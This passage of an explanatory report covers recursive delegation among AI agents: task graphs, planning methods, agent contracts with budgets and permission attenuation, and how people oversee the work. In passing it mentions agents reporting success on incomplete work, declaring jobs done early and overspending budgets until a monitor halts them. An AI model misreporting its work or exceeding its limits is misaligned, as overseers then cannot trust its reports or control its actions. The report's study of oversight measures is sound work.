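# Recursive delegation among AI agents: how goals are split into contracts and how people can oversee the resulting task graphs

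## Goals, task graphs and contracts among AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Most current agents combine a large language model, which generates text, with software that lets the model run commands, read files and search the web, and returns the results to it. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness" and describes an agent as a loop around the model and its harness. If the harness includes a tool for starting other agents, an agent can split a large goal into smaller tasks, delegate them and combine the results. Delegation becomes recursive when the new agents also have this tool and use it to delegate parts of their own tasks.

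Decomposition splits a goal into smaller tasks that together should achieve it. Delegation hands a task to another agent, along with the authority and resources to do it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation differs from decomposition because it assigns responsibility as well as work, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. An agent that splits a task, delegates the parts and combines the results is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are its sub-agents. The terms of a delegated task form a contract, which covers the inputs, the required output, the limits and how to judge success. The contract need not be legally binding and is often just a few paragraphs of text. A sub-agent that passes on part of its task issues a sub-contract.

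### How one agent hands work to another

*Create custom subagents*, from the AI company Anthropic, documents each step of delegation in its programming tool Claude Code. The parent agent writes a message that summarises the task, and the software then starts a new instance of a model with a fresh context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this window as all the text a model can draw on while it writes an answer, including the answer itself. The window works as the model's short-term memory, separate from what it learned in training.

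Most sub-agents start with a context window that contains standing instructions, the parent's message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code. The window doesn't include the parent's conversation with the user or the files the parent has already read. A fork, which is a special kind of sub-agent, does start with a copy of the whole conversation. A sub-agent's searches, commands and intermediate results stay in its own window, and only its final message returns to the parent. For instance, a sub-agent that runs software tests may produce thousands of lines of output and send back only the names of four tests that failed.

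This channel is deliberately narrow. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that everything an agent reads stays in its context window, which slows the agent down and adds to the cost. Sub-agents keep that material out of the parent's window, and several can work on independent tasks at once. A sub-agent that reviews code also starts without the assumptions of the agent that wrote it. But each sub-agent uses additional computing resources and adds a layer between the developer and the work. The guide advises against delegating small jobs or sequences in which each step needs the full output of the previous one.

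Settings determine how much authority an agent passes to its sub-agents. In Claude Code, a sub-agent inherits all of its parent's tools unless its definition lists fewer, so by default a sub-agent that only needs to read files can also change them. Since version 2.1.172, sub-agents can start other sub-agents, up to a fixed limit of five levels below the main conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts one verifier for each problem it finds; the user receives only the reviewer's summary. In Codex, a comparable tool, the limit is a setting that defaults to one level, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

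### A billing service and its task graph

Suppose a firm's billing service consists of a program that issues invoices and a database that stores them. A manager tells an agent, in one sentence, to move the service to a new database without losing any invoices and with at most 10 minutes of downtime. The agent acts as orchestrator and issues five sub-contracts. One of them concerns the schema, which defines the database's tables and the type of value each column may hold.

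| Sub-contract | Required result | Needs the results of |
|---|---|---|
| List the data | An inventory of all tables and invoices in the old database | No other task |
| Translate the schema | An equivalent structure in the new database | List the data |
| Copy the data | Every record in the inventory, stored in the new database | List the data; translate the schema |
| Adapt the program | A billing program that works with the new database | Translate the schema |
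| Switch over and verify | A live service on the new database, within the downtime limit and with every invoice present | List the data; copy the data; adapt the program |

A task graph consists of tasks, called nodes, and the dependencies between them. Drawing only the delegations gives a tree, with the manager's goal at the top and five branches below it, each task having exactly one parent. The tree shows who gave a task to whom, but not that copying has to wait for the new schema. Showing the dependencies takes seven more arrows, one for each dependency in the table. Because two of these arrows meet at the copying and three at the switch-over, the drawing is no longer a tree. The same distinction appears in research on automated planning. In *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026), a decomposition tree leads from the initial task down to executable actions, while a task network also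 includes an ordering relation among its tasks.

The arrows must not form a cycle. If the copying waited for the switch-over and the switch-over waited for the copying, neither could ever start. Mathematicians call a graph whose arrows form no cycles a directed acyclic graph. If the final check fails and the program needs another change, that change enters the graph as a new task, so repairs do not create a cycle.

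The graph also shows how much time extra agents can save. Copying the data and adapting the program do not depend on each other, so two agents can do them at the same time. But listing, translating, copying and switching over must happen in that order, and adding agents will not shorten this four-step chain unless someone splits the steps differently.

Depth is the number of delegation steps between the original goal and a task, so the five sub-contracts lie at depth one. The branching factor is the number of sub-tasks into which a task splits, here five. Suppose the agent that adapts the program finds three separate parts in it, which issue invoices, record payments and produce monthly reports, and writes a sub-contract for each. The orchestrator may never learn of this split. The three new tasks lie at depth two, and the graph now has nine nodes, counting the original goal. Seven are leaves,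 which are tasks that an agent carries out without splitting them further. The agent that issued the three sub-contracts has to check each result against its success conditions (verification) and combine the three into one working program (aggregation).

Dependencies affect the quality of the work as well as its order. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and that coordination becomes much harder when they rely on each other's work. In one of its experiments, 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws, and an agent that missed a flaw did not undermine the others' findings. In the billing move, by contrast, a table missing from the inventory may also be missing from the schema, the copy and the final check. Results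 may also change before they reach the next agent. When Claude Code runs sub-agents in sequence, each one reports to the parent, which selects the parts that seem relevant and passes them on.

### Planning with prepared methods

Computer scientists worked on decomposing tasks long before language models. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces this kind of planning back to NOAH, a 1975 planner. A hierarchical task network planner distinguishes primitive tasks, which a machine can execute directly, from compound tasks, which it cannot. For each compound task, people write one or more methods in advance, which are rules for replacing the task with a network of smaller ones. The planner picks a compound task, applies a method, and repeats until only primitive tasks remain.

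*UMCP* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defined the procedure precisely. A method is a pair (α, d), where α is the task to be replaced and d is a task network, a list of labelled tasks with a formula of constraints. The constraint n ≺ n′ means that task n must come before task n′, and (n, l, n′) means that the condition l must hold from the end of n to the start of n′. A method for the billing move would need both kinds of constraint. Translating the schema must come before copying the data, and between the copying and the switch-over the old database must not receive any invoice that the new one lacks. After each replacement, procedures called critics check for conflicts between tasks, such as one task undoing what another needs, and suggest ways to resolve them.

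Erol and colleagues proved their planner sound and complete, which means that any plan it returns achieves the task, and if it reports failure, no plan exists. But the proof takes the methods as given, and good methods take a lot of work to write. In 2000, the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, a well-known planner, because badly written knowledge supplied by its users led to plans that did not solve the problems. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) still lists the time needed to encode this knowledge as a drawback of the approach.

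### The Contract Net Protocol

A planner of this type determines what the tasks are, but not who should do them. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, addressed that problem for a network of computers without central control. A computer with a task to assign becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract to one bidder, the contractor, which sends back reports and a final result.

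Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulated network that tracked vehicle traffic. Announcements and bids let managers and contractors each choose by their own criteria. The managers, which had computing power but no sensors, selected for contractors with varied sensors spread across their area. The sensor computers favored the nearest manager to keep communication overhead low.

Several features of the protocol carry over to present-day agents. Manager and contractor are only roles, so a contractor may split its task, announce the parts and manage the resulting contracts, which is now called recursive delegation. When a manager terminates a contract, the contractor must also end all of its outstanding sub-contracts. If the right computer for a task is already known, the manager can skip the bidding and send a "directed contract", which the recipient may refuse with a reason. Delegation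 in Claude Code looks most like this last case, since the parent picks a sub-agent by its written description, without bidding. Tomašev and colleagues would like to bring bidding back, in markets where agents and people compete for tasks. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use contracts to set bounds on how a task may be done, such as a budget and a time limit, rather than to find someone to do it.

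Smith's protocol specified which kinds of information a message must contain, but left users what he called the "difficult task" of specifying the content for each kind of problem. He thought the protocol was best suited to problems that break into relatively independent sub-tasks, a condition the billing move only partly meets.

### What language models changed

Both older approaches need people to prepare the hard part in advance, either the methods or the content of the messages. A language model can produce both in ordinary language during the work, so nobody at the firm has to write a method for moving a database. The orchestrator composes the five sub-contracts from the manager's sentence, what the model learnt in training and what it finds in the firm's code. It can do the same for a goal that no engineer foresaw, which is the main reason delegation among agents has spread beyond the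 narrow domains of the older planners.

In exchange, the firm gives up stored methods, which engineers can inspect, test and reuse. An orchestrator may split the same goal differently on another day, and a proof like that of Erol and colleagues does not cover a split written in English. Even "lose no invoice" does not specify whether cancelled or draft invoices count. A critic could search a formal network for a violated constraint, but in English some agent has to notice the ambiguity and decide what to do about it.

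People can still set parts of the process in advance by writing a sub-agent's standing instructions, limiting its tools, and prescribing how the work is divided. OpenAI recommends that a request for sub-agents state how to divide the work, whether to wait for all of them before continuing, and what kind of summary to return. At its highest setting, though, ChatGPT can hand suitable work to sub-agents without a request from the user.

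### What the manager approved

Oversight is the ability of a responsible person to understand, correct or stop the work. Claude Code lets a user view the tree of running sub-agents and keeps a transcript of each, by default for 30 days. When a sub-agent needs permission for an action, the request goes to the user, and no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. But each request covers only one action, so the manager in the example could allow the command that shuts down the old database without having read the contract behind it.

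Tomašev and colleagues consider the work that AI agents pass among themselves currently too opaque for robust oversight, partly because an observer cannot easily tell incompetence from malice. In a graph of nine tasks, a patient manager with some technical knowledge could compensate by reading everything. Oversight of a larger graph is tractable only if the overseer has enough time, skill and money for it. The manager is responsible for the invoices but approved only one sentence about them. Agents wrote all the contracts, sub-contracts and reports that the work is done. How much of that can a person check, and who or what can check the rest?

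## How an agent splits a goal and decides when to stop

Where the orchestrator draws the boundaries between tasks largely determines what people can check later. In the billing move, it could stop at five sub-contracts or go on to split the copying table by table. Feng and colleagues say that splitting produces executable units of work, along with their dependencies, order and the constraints on verifying them. An agent also needs a rule for when to stop, because it can always split a task further.

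### Planning everything first

In the simplest procedure, plan-and-execute, a language model uses the goal and whatever information it has at the start to write a complete list of sub-tasks. An executor, a model that can take actions, then carries them out one by one. The plan is fixed, so a person can read all of it before the executor starts, as the manager could have read the five billing sub-contracts.

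The planner has to guess how difficult each step will be. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must put a clean mug on a desk in a text-based household game. A reasonable plan is to find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. But finding the mug may take one look or a search of every cupboard, and if the executor gives up, the whole task fails. A longer plan doesn't help if it rests on wrong assumptions about where the mug is.

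Prasad and colleagues tested the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. In the household game, planning first succeeded in 43.3% of tasks, the same as ReAct, a method in which the agent chooses one action after another. In a simulated online shop, planning first succeeded in 17% of tasks and ReAct in 32%. Planning first did better only in a crafting game (27% against 19%), where each recipe already lists its parts.

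The billing plan has the same weakness. Suppose some old invoices exist only as scanned files outside the database. If the orchestrator writes all five sub-contracts before checking for such files, the sub-contracts won't mention them, and an agent that follows its contract exactly will leave them behind.

### Splitting only after a failed attempt

ADaPT, the method that Prasad and colleagues proposed, postpones planning until the executor gets stuck:

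1. The executor attempts the whole task and ends by reporting either success or failure.
2. After a failure, a planner splits the task, typically into three to five sub-tasks. It joins them with AND if all must succeed in order, or with OR if one success is enough.
3. The procedure starts again on each sub-task, until the executor succeeds or the splitting reaches a preset depth.

The procedure takes a task and a depth limit, and returns a result and a tree that is deeper where the executor had more trouble. Joining subtasks with OR suits searches. For example, an agent looking for a mug checks the countertop first, and checks the cabinet only if the mug isn't there.

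The success rate rose to 71.6% in the household game, 44% in the shop and 52% in the crafting game. Methods that retried the whole task made a similar number of calls to the model and did worse, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The agent also split harder tasks more deeply. Counting the undivided attempt as the first level, successful runs averaged 1.9 levels for recipes with two levels of ingredients and 2.8 for recipes with three.

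The decision to split a task depends on the executor's own report of success or failure. In these games the reports closely matched the true outcomes, but Prasad and colleagues point to other studies in which models judged their own work poorly, and they suggest adding external verifiers. If an agent copies only 98% of the invoices but reports success, the task is never split. A failed attempt may also do damage. In a game it wastes a few moves, but a failed attempt to switch over the billing service could leave customers without invoices. For a step like that, someone has to decide on the split beforehand or let the agent practise on a copy.

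### Revising the list after each result

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, combine a full plan with constant revision. The agent writes the whole list of sub-tasks but commits only to the first. In their notation, a planning function π takes the context C, which at the start contains the goal, one worked example and the first observation. It returns a short piece of reasoning T and an ordered list S:

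(T, S = ⟨s₀, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁⟩) ← π(C)

If s₀ is an action the environment can execute directly, the agent executes it and adds the observation to C. Otherwise, the procedure calls itself on s₀ and produces a more detailed list. In both cases, it then copies the remaining items, s₁ onwards, back into C, and the model revises them based on what happened. The procedure ends when the list is empty, and outputs the finished task and a context in which the plan has changed many times.

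The context window typically covers the last 64 exchanges, so a long sub-task could push the parent's list out of it. Copying the list back prevents this by keeping it among the most recent messages. ReCAP does all this within one agent, so it splits tasks without delegating them.

In a simulated kitchen where a lettuce blocked the cutting board, an agent using ReAct repeatedly stacked an onion on the lettuce and took it off again. The ReCAP agent noticed the loop, moved the lettuce to an empty table and cut the onion. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, ReCAP completed 70% of the kitchen tasks, compared with 38% for ReAct and 40% for ADaPT. When cooking took time and the agent had to do other work while waiting, ReCAP completed 53%, ReAct 24% and ADaPT 14%. But on fact-checking tasks of ten steps or fewer, ReCAP and ReAct tied at 63.5%.

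The revisions are expensive. ReCAP scored 91% on the 134 tasks of the household game, compared with 84% for ReAct, but it cost $118.40 rather than $37.89. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the model makes every decision about splitting, acting and backtracking without external validation, so a misread result can spoil the rest of the list. The revisions also make oversight harder, because by the afternoon the agent may be following quite a different plan from the one the manager approved in the morning.

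### Writing a program that launches the sub-agents

In all three procedures so far, the plan is text in a model's context. An agent can also write the plan as a program and run it. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies a parent agent that first inspects the task's material to see how much work there is. If there are up to five pieces, the parent starts the sub-agents directly. If there are more, it writes a script that starts one sub-agent for each piece or group of pieces, runs them in parallel, collects their answers from a shared file and prints a combined answer. The parent never receives the sub-agents' reasoning. Each sub-agent has the same tools as the parent and can write its own script, by default down to a depth of three.

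The script-writing agent was tested on 199 questions about documents of up to 4 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Each answer required combining information from entries throughout the document. In earlier research, a single coding agent that mostly searched the entries for text patterns scored 71.75%. With the same model, GPT-5, the script-writing agent scored 81.36%, a gain of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 14.8).

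The method fails if the parent writes a faulty script or none at all. Lumer and colleagues attribute some lost points to cases in which the parent answered without launching sub-agents, but this conflicts with their report that it wrote a script for every question. They did not measure what the runs cost. The entries were also independent of one another, unlike the tasks in the billing move.

Claude Code offers a commercial version. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a dynamic workflow as a script, written by Claude for the task at hand, that a separate program executes in the background. Intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer enters Claude's context. A short workflow for copying the billing data might look like this:

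```javascript
const found = await agent("List all tables in the old database",
                          { schema: tableList })
const copies = await pipeline(found.names, name =>
  agent(`Copy the table ${name} and compare the records`))
return copies.filter(Boolean)
```

The first command starts a sub-agent that lists the tables in a prescribed format. The second starts one sub-agent for each table listed. The last returns their reports. If a sub-agent's answer doesn't fit a prescribed format, Claude Code makes it try again, and by default the call fails after five attempts. This check covers only the answer's format, so a correctly formatted list with a table missing would pass.

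Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains why long tasks go wrong when one agent plans and works in the same context. Claude may declare the job done early, for example after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It also tends to favor its own findings when judging them, and it gradually loses track of constraints. If a script loops over the list instead, it runs once for each item. The script can also contain the stopping rule, such as ending a search for faulty tests after two rounds in a row find nothing new.

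The largest example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner used one workflow to determine how long each piece of data must stay valid in memory. A second workflow rewrote the code file by file, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers for each file. A loop then fixed build and test failures. The port took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines, and 99.8% of the existing tests passed. At the time of the announcement, it was not yet in production. The project suited this approach unusually well because the agents could use the old files as a task list and check their work against the old tests.

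### What an overseer gains from a plan in code

A script exists before the work starts, so a person can read it and object. Claude Code can show the planned phases and offer the full script before a run. The user can compare it with the script of an earlier run, edit it and ask for a relaunch. A team can save it with the rest of its code. Claude Code prevents the script from using the clock or random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to sub-agents.

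Reading the script can reveal problems that a progress report would leave out. In the billing workflow above, a sub-agent that fails leaves an empty result, and the last line removes empty results. If the copy of the payments table fails, the final answer covers the other tables and doesn't mention payments. An engineer who notices this can change the line to list the failures. If an orchestrator instead decides at each turn what to pass on, the engineer has no such line to correct.

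The manager can also use the boundary between two scripts as a checkpoint. A running workflow pauses for permission requests and usage limits but takes no other input from the user. For approval between stages, Anthropic recommends running each stage as its own workflow. If the copying and the switch-over are separate workflows, the manager can inspect the copy before the switch-over starts.

However, the script can run without anyone reading it. In Claude Code's "auto" mode the user approves only the first launch, and with permission checks bypassed every run starts immediately. The script also leaves a lot undecided. The number of sub-agents depends on how many tables the first one finds, and under the method that Lumer and colleagues studied, a sub-agent may write another script after someone has approved the first. A plan in code makes the top level of the task graph readable, but the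 English instructions inside it are as vague as before. For example, "compare the records" could mean counting them or comparing every field.

### Delegating only what someone can verify

Each of these four procedures stops splitting when an agent seems able to do the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which they call contract-first decomposition: an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, too costly or too complex to verify, the agent has to split the task again. As pseudocode, the rule reads:

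```
ASSIGN(task):
    if a precise, affordable check exists for the result:
        delegate the task, with the check in its contract
    else:
        for each part in SPLIT(task):
            ASSIGN(part)
```

The check might be a formal proof or a unit test, a small program that tests one piece of code. The two conditions can lead to opposite decisions. If an agent can write a good 200-page report that nobody has time to check, ADaPT would leave the task whole, but contract-first decomposition would split it. Tomašev and colleagues argue for the rule as part of a proposed framework but report no experiment.

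In the billing move, the rule treats two of the five sub-contracts differently. Copying the data can be checked precisely, because a program can count the records in both databases and compare each record's checksum, a short code computed from its contents. The orchestrator can therefore delegate the copying as a single task. It may still split the work by table to save time, but the rule doesn't require it.

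Adapting the program is harder, because the contract requires a program that "works" with the new database and no single test can show that it does. So the agent splits the task, as before, into invoices, payments and monthly reports. For invoices, it can run last month's orders through the old and new programs and compare the results. It can test payments the same way, using recorded payments. The agent can delegate these two tasks because it now has a way to check each one.

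The agent has to split the monthly reports again, into figures and layout. It can check the figures against the old ones, but suppose the old layout relied on a tool that the new database lacks. Someone then has to design a new layout that the finance team finds clear. The agent could split the layout into headings, column order and charts, but none of these has a precise test for clarity either. An agent that followed the pseudocode literally would keep splitting this branch forever.

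### When further splitting doesn't help

Tomašev and colleagues rely on people for goals like this one. The agent that splits the goal marks certain nodes to be assigned to people, either because AI agents are unreliable at the task or because the field requires human judgement. Their example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, which typically needs a person to say what counts as good and to give feedback on several drafts. In the billing graph, the layout would become a leaf for someone in the finance team. That person is slower and more expensive than an agent, so any task that needs the layout may have to wait. People can also disagree about a subjective result even when they have precise criteria, so human judgement doesn't remove all doubt.

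Other requirements can't be assigned to any single sub-task. Every sub-task may pass its check and the service may still be down for longer than the 10 minutes allowed, because downtime depends on how the final steps fit together. Someone has to test downtime on the combined result.

Each split also adds work. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation overhead as the total resources needed to negotiate, write contracts and verify results, plus the computation the delegating agent uses to make these decisions. Dividing the program into three parts, for instance, adds three contracts to write and three results to check. For small tasks, this overhead can exceed the value of the task.

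They therefore propose a complexity floor, below which an agent skips the delegation procedure and does the task directly. Tasks below the floor are short, predictable and low in stakes, such as correcting a heading in a report. Deleting the old database may take only one command, but it is above the floor because a mistake could destroy the invoices.

With both exceptions, the rule becomes:

```
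ASSIGN(task):
    if the task is short, predictable and low in stakes:
        do it directly
    else if a precise, affordable check exists for the result:
        delegate the task, with the check in its contract
    else if the result depends on human judgement:
        give the task to a person
    else:
        for each part in SPLIT(task):
            ASSIGN(part)
```

Tomašev and colleagues describe the exceptions in prose, so the order of the conditions is only one possible reading. The order matters because an agent that looks for a check first may settle for a measurable substitute, such as a limit on the number of columns, and never ask the finance team whether the report is clear.

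The rule now gives the layout branch a stopping point, but an agent still has to judge whether each condition holds, and the framework gives no figure for the complexity floor. If the agent mistakes a loose check for a precise one, it will delegate the task and later accept a poor result. ADaPT had a similar weakness because it relied on the executor's own report of success. The risk is easier to limit here because the contract includes the check before work begins, so a person or another agent can examine it.

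### Recording sub-tasks without starting new agents

The complexity floor saves money, but it also keeps small tasks out of the task graph, because an agent that does a small task itself writes no contract for it. If agents had to delegate every sub-task to make it visible, they would incur the overhead that the floor is meant to avoid.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spine*, separate the two decisions. The agent marks where each sub-task begins and ends, whether or not it starts another agent to do the work. It has four commands:

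| Command | Effect | Example from the billing move |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Begins a sub-task within the current one | The agent adapting the program starts on payments |
| Close | Ends the sub-task and submits a result | It reports that the payment tests pass |
| Next | Closes one sub-task and opens another at the same level | It finishes payments and starts on reports |
| Spawn | Gives independent sub-tasks to other agents and collects the results | It hands invoices and payments to two sub-agents |

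The software keeps a tree that stores the description, full work history and result of each sub-task the agent has completed itself. While a sub-task is open, its history also stays in the agent's context. After the agent closes it, only the result remains in the context. In one recorded run, closing a sub-task reduced the model's input from 65,815 tokens to 19,207.

Xiang and colleagues added Spine to Codex and tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 98 development milestones from seven software projects. They compared it with unmodified Codex and with a version in which agents delegated sub-tasks recursively.

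| Method | Milestones completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Codex | 14 | $681 |
| Recursive delegation | 17 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 19 | $461 |

Most of the extra cost of recursive delegation came from the sub-agents, which made about three-quarters of its 32,650 requests to the model. Spine made 8,792 requests in total. When Xiang and colleagues removed the markers from the model's input on three of the projects, costs rose by 30 to 42% and fewer milestones succeeded. So much of the benefit of splitting a task seems to come from keeping track of its parts, which doesn't require another agent.

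Xiang and colleagues designed Spine to save context and money, but the tree could also help an overseer. The manager could see that the agent treated payments as a separate task and read how it tested them, even though the agent issued no sub-contract. The parent's tree records less about spawned tasks, because it stores only the results the other agents returned. The record also depends on the agent marking its sub-tasks sensibly, and an agent that never uses Open leaves one long, undivided history. Since the tree has no separate entry for success conditions, an agent can close a sub-task with "tests pass" when nobody has stated which tests it had to pass.

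## What a contract between agents specifies and enforces

The contract that Ye and Tan propose has an entry for success conditions, which Spine's tree lacks, and it limits what an agent may spend. They start from an incident in late 2025, when two of the four agents in a research system got stuck in a loop of asking for clarification. The loop ran undetected for eleven days and cost $47,000.

### The seven parts

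Ye and Tan write a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The table fills in these seven parts, using invented figures, for the agent that copies the billing data.

| Part | What it specifies | Copying the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (I) | What the agent receives | The inventory, the new schema and the addresses of both databases |
| Outputs (O) | The format and minimum quality of the result | The filled tables and a report with a record count for each |
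| Skills (S) | The tools and knowledge the agent may use | Read the old database, write to the new one, compare checksums |
| Resources (R) | Limits on tokens, calls, searches and money | 200,000 tokens and 500 database calls |
| Time (T) | The start and the longest permitted duration | Four hours from activation |
| Success conditions (Φ) | Measurable conditions, each with a weight | Every record is present, every checksum matches, the report is complete |
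| Termination conditions (Ψ) | Events that end the contract even without success | Budget or time runs out, the orchestrator cancels, the new database fails |

Each success condition φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the conditions it has met reach a threshold θ:

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

The term 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Weights suit a research summary, where good coverage can make up for clumsy formatting, but they are risky for invoices. Suppose the three conditions in the table have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.7. An agent that copies every record and completes the report reaches 0.7 and fulfils the contract, even if some amounts are wrong. To make every condition compulsory, the orchestrator has to set the threshold to the sum of the weights.

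A contract begins as a draft. When the orchestrator activates it, the software reserves the resources and starts monitoring. An active contract then ends in exactly one of four states:

- **Fulfilled:** the agent meets the success conditions within its limits.
- **Violated:** the agent uses up one of its resources first, for example all 200,000 tokens with three tables still to copy.
- **Expired:** the four hours run out.
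- **Terminated:** someone cancels the contract, however far the work has got.

These states describe one contract at a time, so the software also needs a rule like Smith's, under which ending a contract ends its sub-contracts. "Fulfilled" means only that the stated conditions hold, so five fulfilled sub-contracts don't guarantee a successful move.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose the orchestrator has a budget B of 1,000,000 tokens for the whole move. Ye and Tan recommend holding back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, for coordination and surprises. With a reserve of 10%, the orchestrator can hand out 900,000 tokens. It can do this in proportion to how complex each task seems, where ωⱼ is the estimate for task j and bⱼ its budget:

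bⱼ = (ωⱼ / Σω) × (B − reserve)

If the orchestrator rates the five tasks 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1, in the order of the original table, then listing the data and switching over get 100,000 tokens each. Translating the schema and copying the data get 200,000 each, and adapting the program gets 300,000. As long as every agent stays within its budget and the orchestrator's own work stays within the reserve, the total cannot exceed the manager's limit:

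total use ≤ Σbⱼ + reserve = 900,000 + 100,000 = 1,000,000

The same argument applies one level down, where the agent that adapts the program keeps 30,000 of its 300,000 tokens and gives 90,000 to each of its three sub-agents. These sub-budgets come out of the 300,000, so they add nothing to the million. Under what Ye and Tan call a conservation law, the budgets of sub-contracts may not sum to more than their parent's budget. This appeals to an overseer because the single budget the manager sets at the top limits the whole graph, including sub-contracts the manager doesn't know about.

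Unused tokens return to a shared pool. If the agent that lists the data needs only 60,000 of its 100,000 tokens, the pool grows from 100,000 to 140,000, and another agent can draw on it. Time limits don't add up the way token budgets do, because some steps can run in parallel. Copying the data and adapting the program can happen during the same four hours, but the total duration of the four steps that must run in sequence has to fit within the deadline.

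An agent can exceed its budget, although the argument assumes it can't. Software can count the tokens used by a call to the model only after the call ends. If the copying agent has used 195,000 tokens and its next call takes 20,000, its total reaches 215,000. A monitor can then block further calls, but it can't undo the call that exceeded the budget.

Each agent can therefore overshoot its budget by one call. If the largest call is m tokens, n agents can exceed their budgets by almost n × m tokens. Five agents with calls of up to 20,000 tokens could use up nearly the whole reserve of 100,000. The three agents working on the program could exceed their budgets by almost 60,000 tokens, nearly twice the reserve at that level. The overshoot matters more at deeper levels, because budgets shrink at every split while a single call can stay as large as before. An orchestrator can reduce the overshoot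 by capping the length of each answer. Agents can't overshoot limits on rounds or tool calls this way, because the software can count those before it allows the next one.

Ye and Tan also have the software report to each agent how much of its budget remains, so that it can economise. They do not treat this as a safeguard, because earlier research found that models often exceed tight limits that appear only in their instructions. A monitor outside the agent enforces the budget by stopping the agent, whether or not it cooperates.

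### What the limits did in experiments

Ye and Tan tested their contracts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small Google models that are now outdated. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote Python code for 70 programming problems, and a second ran tests on it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The pair attempted each problem once with a contract and once without.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
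|---|---|---|
| Limits | 6 rounds | 3 rounds and 50,000 tokens |
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contracts cut token use by 90% (p = 0.0007), but agents solved 37 problems with them and 42 without. If contracts had no effect on success, a gap at least this large would appear in about 13% of such experiments (p = 0.13), so the result neither establishes nor rules out that contracts reduce success.

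The token budget probably contributed little to the savings. Without contracts, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few runaway attempts accounted for much of the token use. With contracts, it was about 3,200. Given that figure and the average, no attempt under contract could have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the 50,000 limit. The savings must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, or from telling the agents about their budgets. The experiment changed all of these at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

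A second experiment tested the division of budgets. An orchestrator gave sub-contracts to a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, with at most 100,000 tokens between them, for 50 research topics. Ye and Tan report zero violations of the conservation law, but they checked only the budgets allocated, not the tokens used. The software blocked any allocation that exceeded the total, so the result confirms that this check works but not that the agents stayed within their limits. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

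Contracts also made the quality of the reports more consistent. The variance was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of that difference came from a single disastrous run without one. When that run is excluded, the variance was 1.4 times lower.

Limits can also be too tight. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. An orchestrator that misjudges a task can therefore cause a failure by writing a contract with limits that are too tight.

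### Passing on less authority

An agent's budget limits how much it does, and the skills in its contract limit what it may do. Claude Code passes on every tool by default. Tomašev and colleagues instead argue for privilege attenuation, which means that an agent delegating part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. This keeps the damage small if an attacker takes over an agent at the edge of the graph.

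*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns the idea into conditions that software can check before a sub-agent starts. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

```
purpose(child)          ⪯  purpose(parent)
data(child)             ⊆  data(parent)
operations(child)       ⊆  operations(parent)
destinations(child)     ⊆  destinations(parent)
delegations left(child) <  delegations left(parent)
```

The symbol ⪯ means that the child's purpose is the same as the parent's or narrower, and ⊆ means that everything in the child's set is also in the parent's. Suppose the orchestrator is allowed to read both billing databases, write to the new one and delete the old one. It gives the copying agent permission only to read the old database and write to the new one. If the copying agent then tries to start a helper that can delete tables, the software blocks it, because the copying agent doesn't have that permission.

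These conditions apply at every level, so no sub-agent can do anything that the orchestrator couldn't. If the manager gives the orchestrator no access to the payroll, no sub-agent can obtain it through delegation. As with the budget, the manager can rely on this without reading the graph. But the conditions only prevent a child from having broader permissions than its parent. They still allow it to have all of its parent's operations and data, as long as it may delegate one time fewer, so someone still has to decide what each task needs.

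Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, describes a credential that could enforce this across different systems. It is a signed digital pass, also called a token but unrelated to the tokens that a model reads:

1. An issuer that the firm trusts signs a root pass for the orchestrator. The pass lists the permitted tools and the values the agent may use with them, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth.
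2. The orchestrator derives a pass for the sub-agent and signs it, without contacting the issuer. The new pass includes a fingerprint of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a different task.
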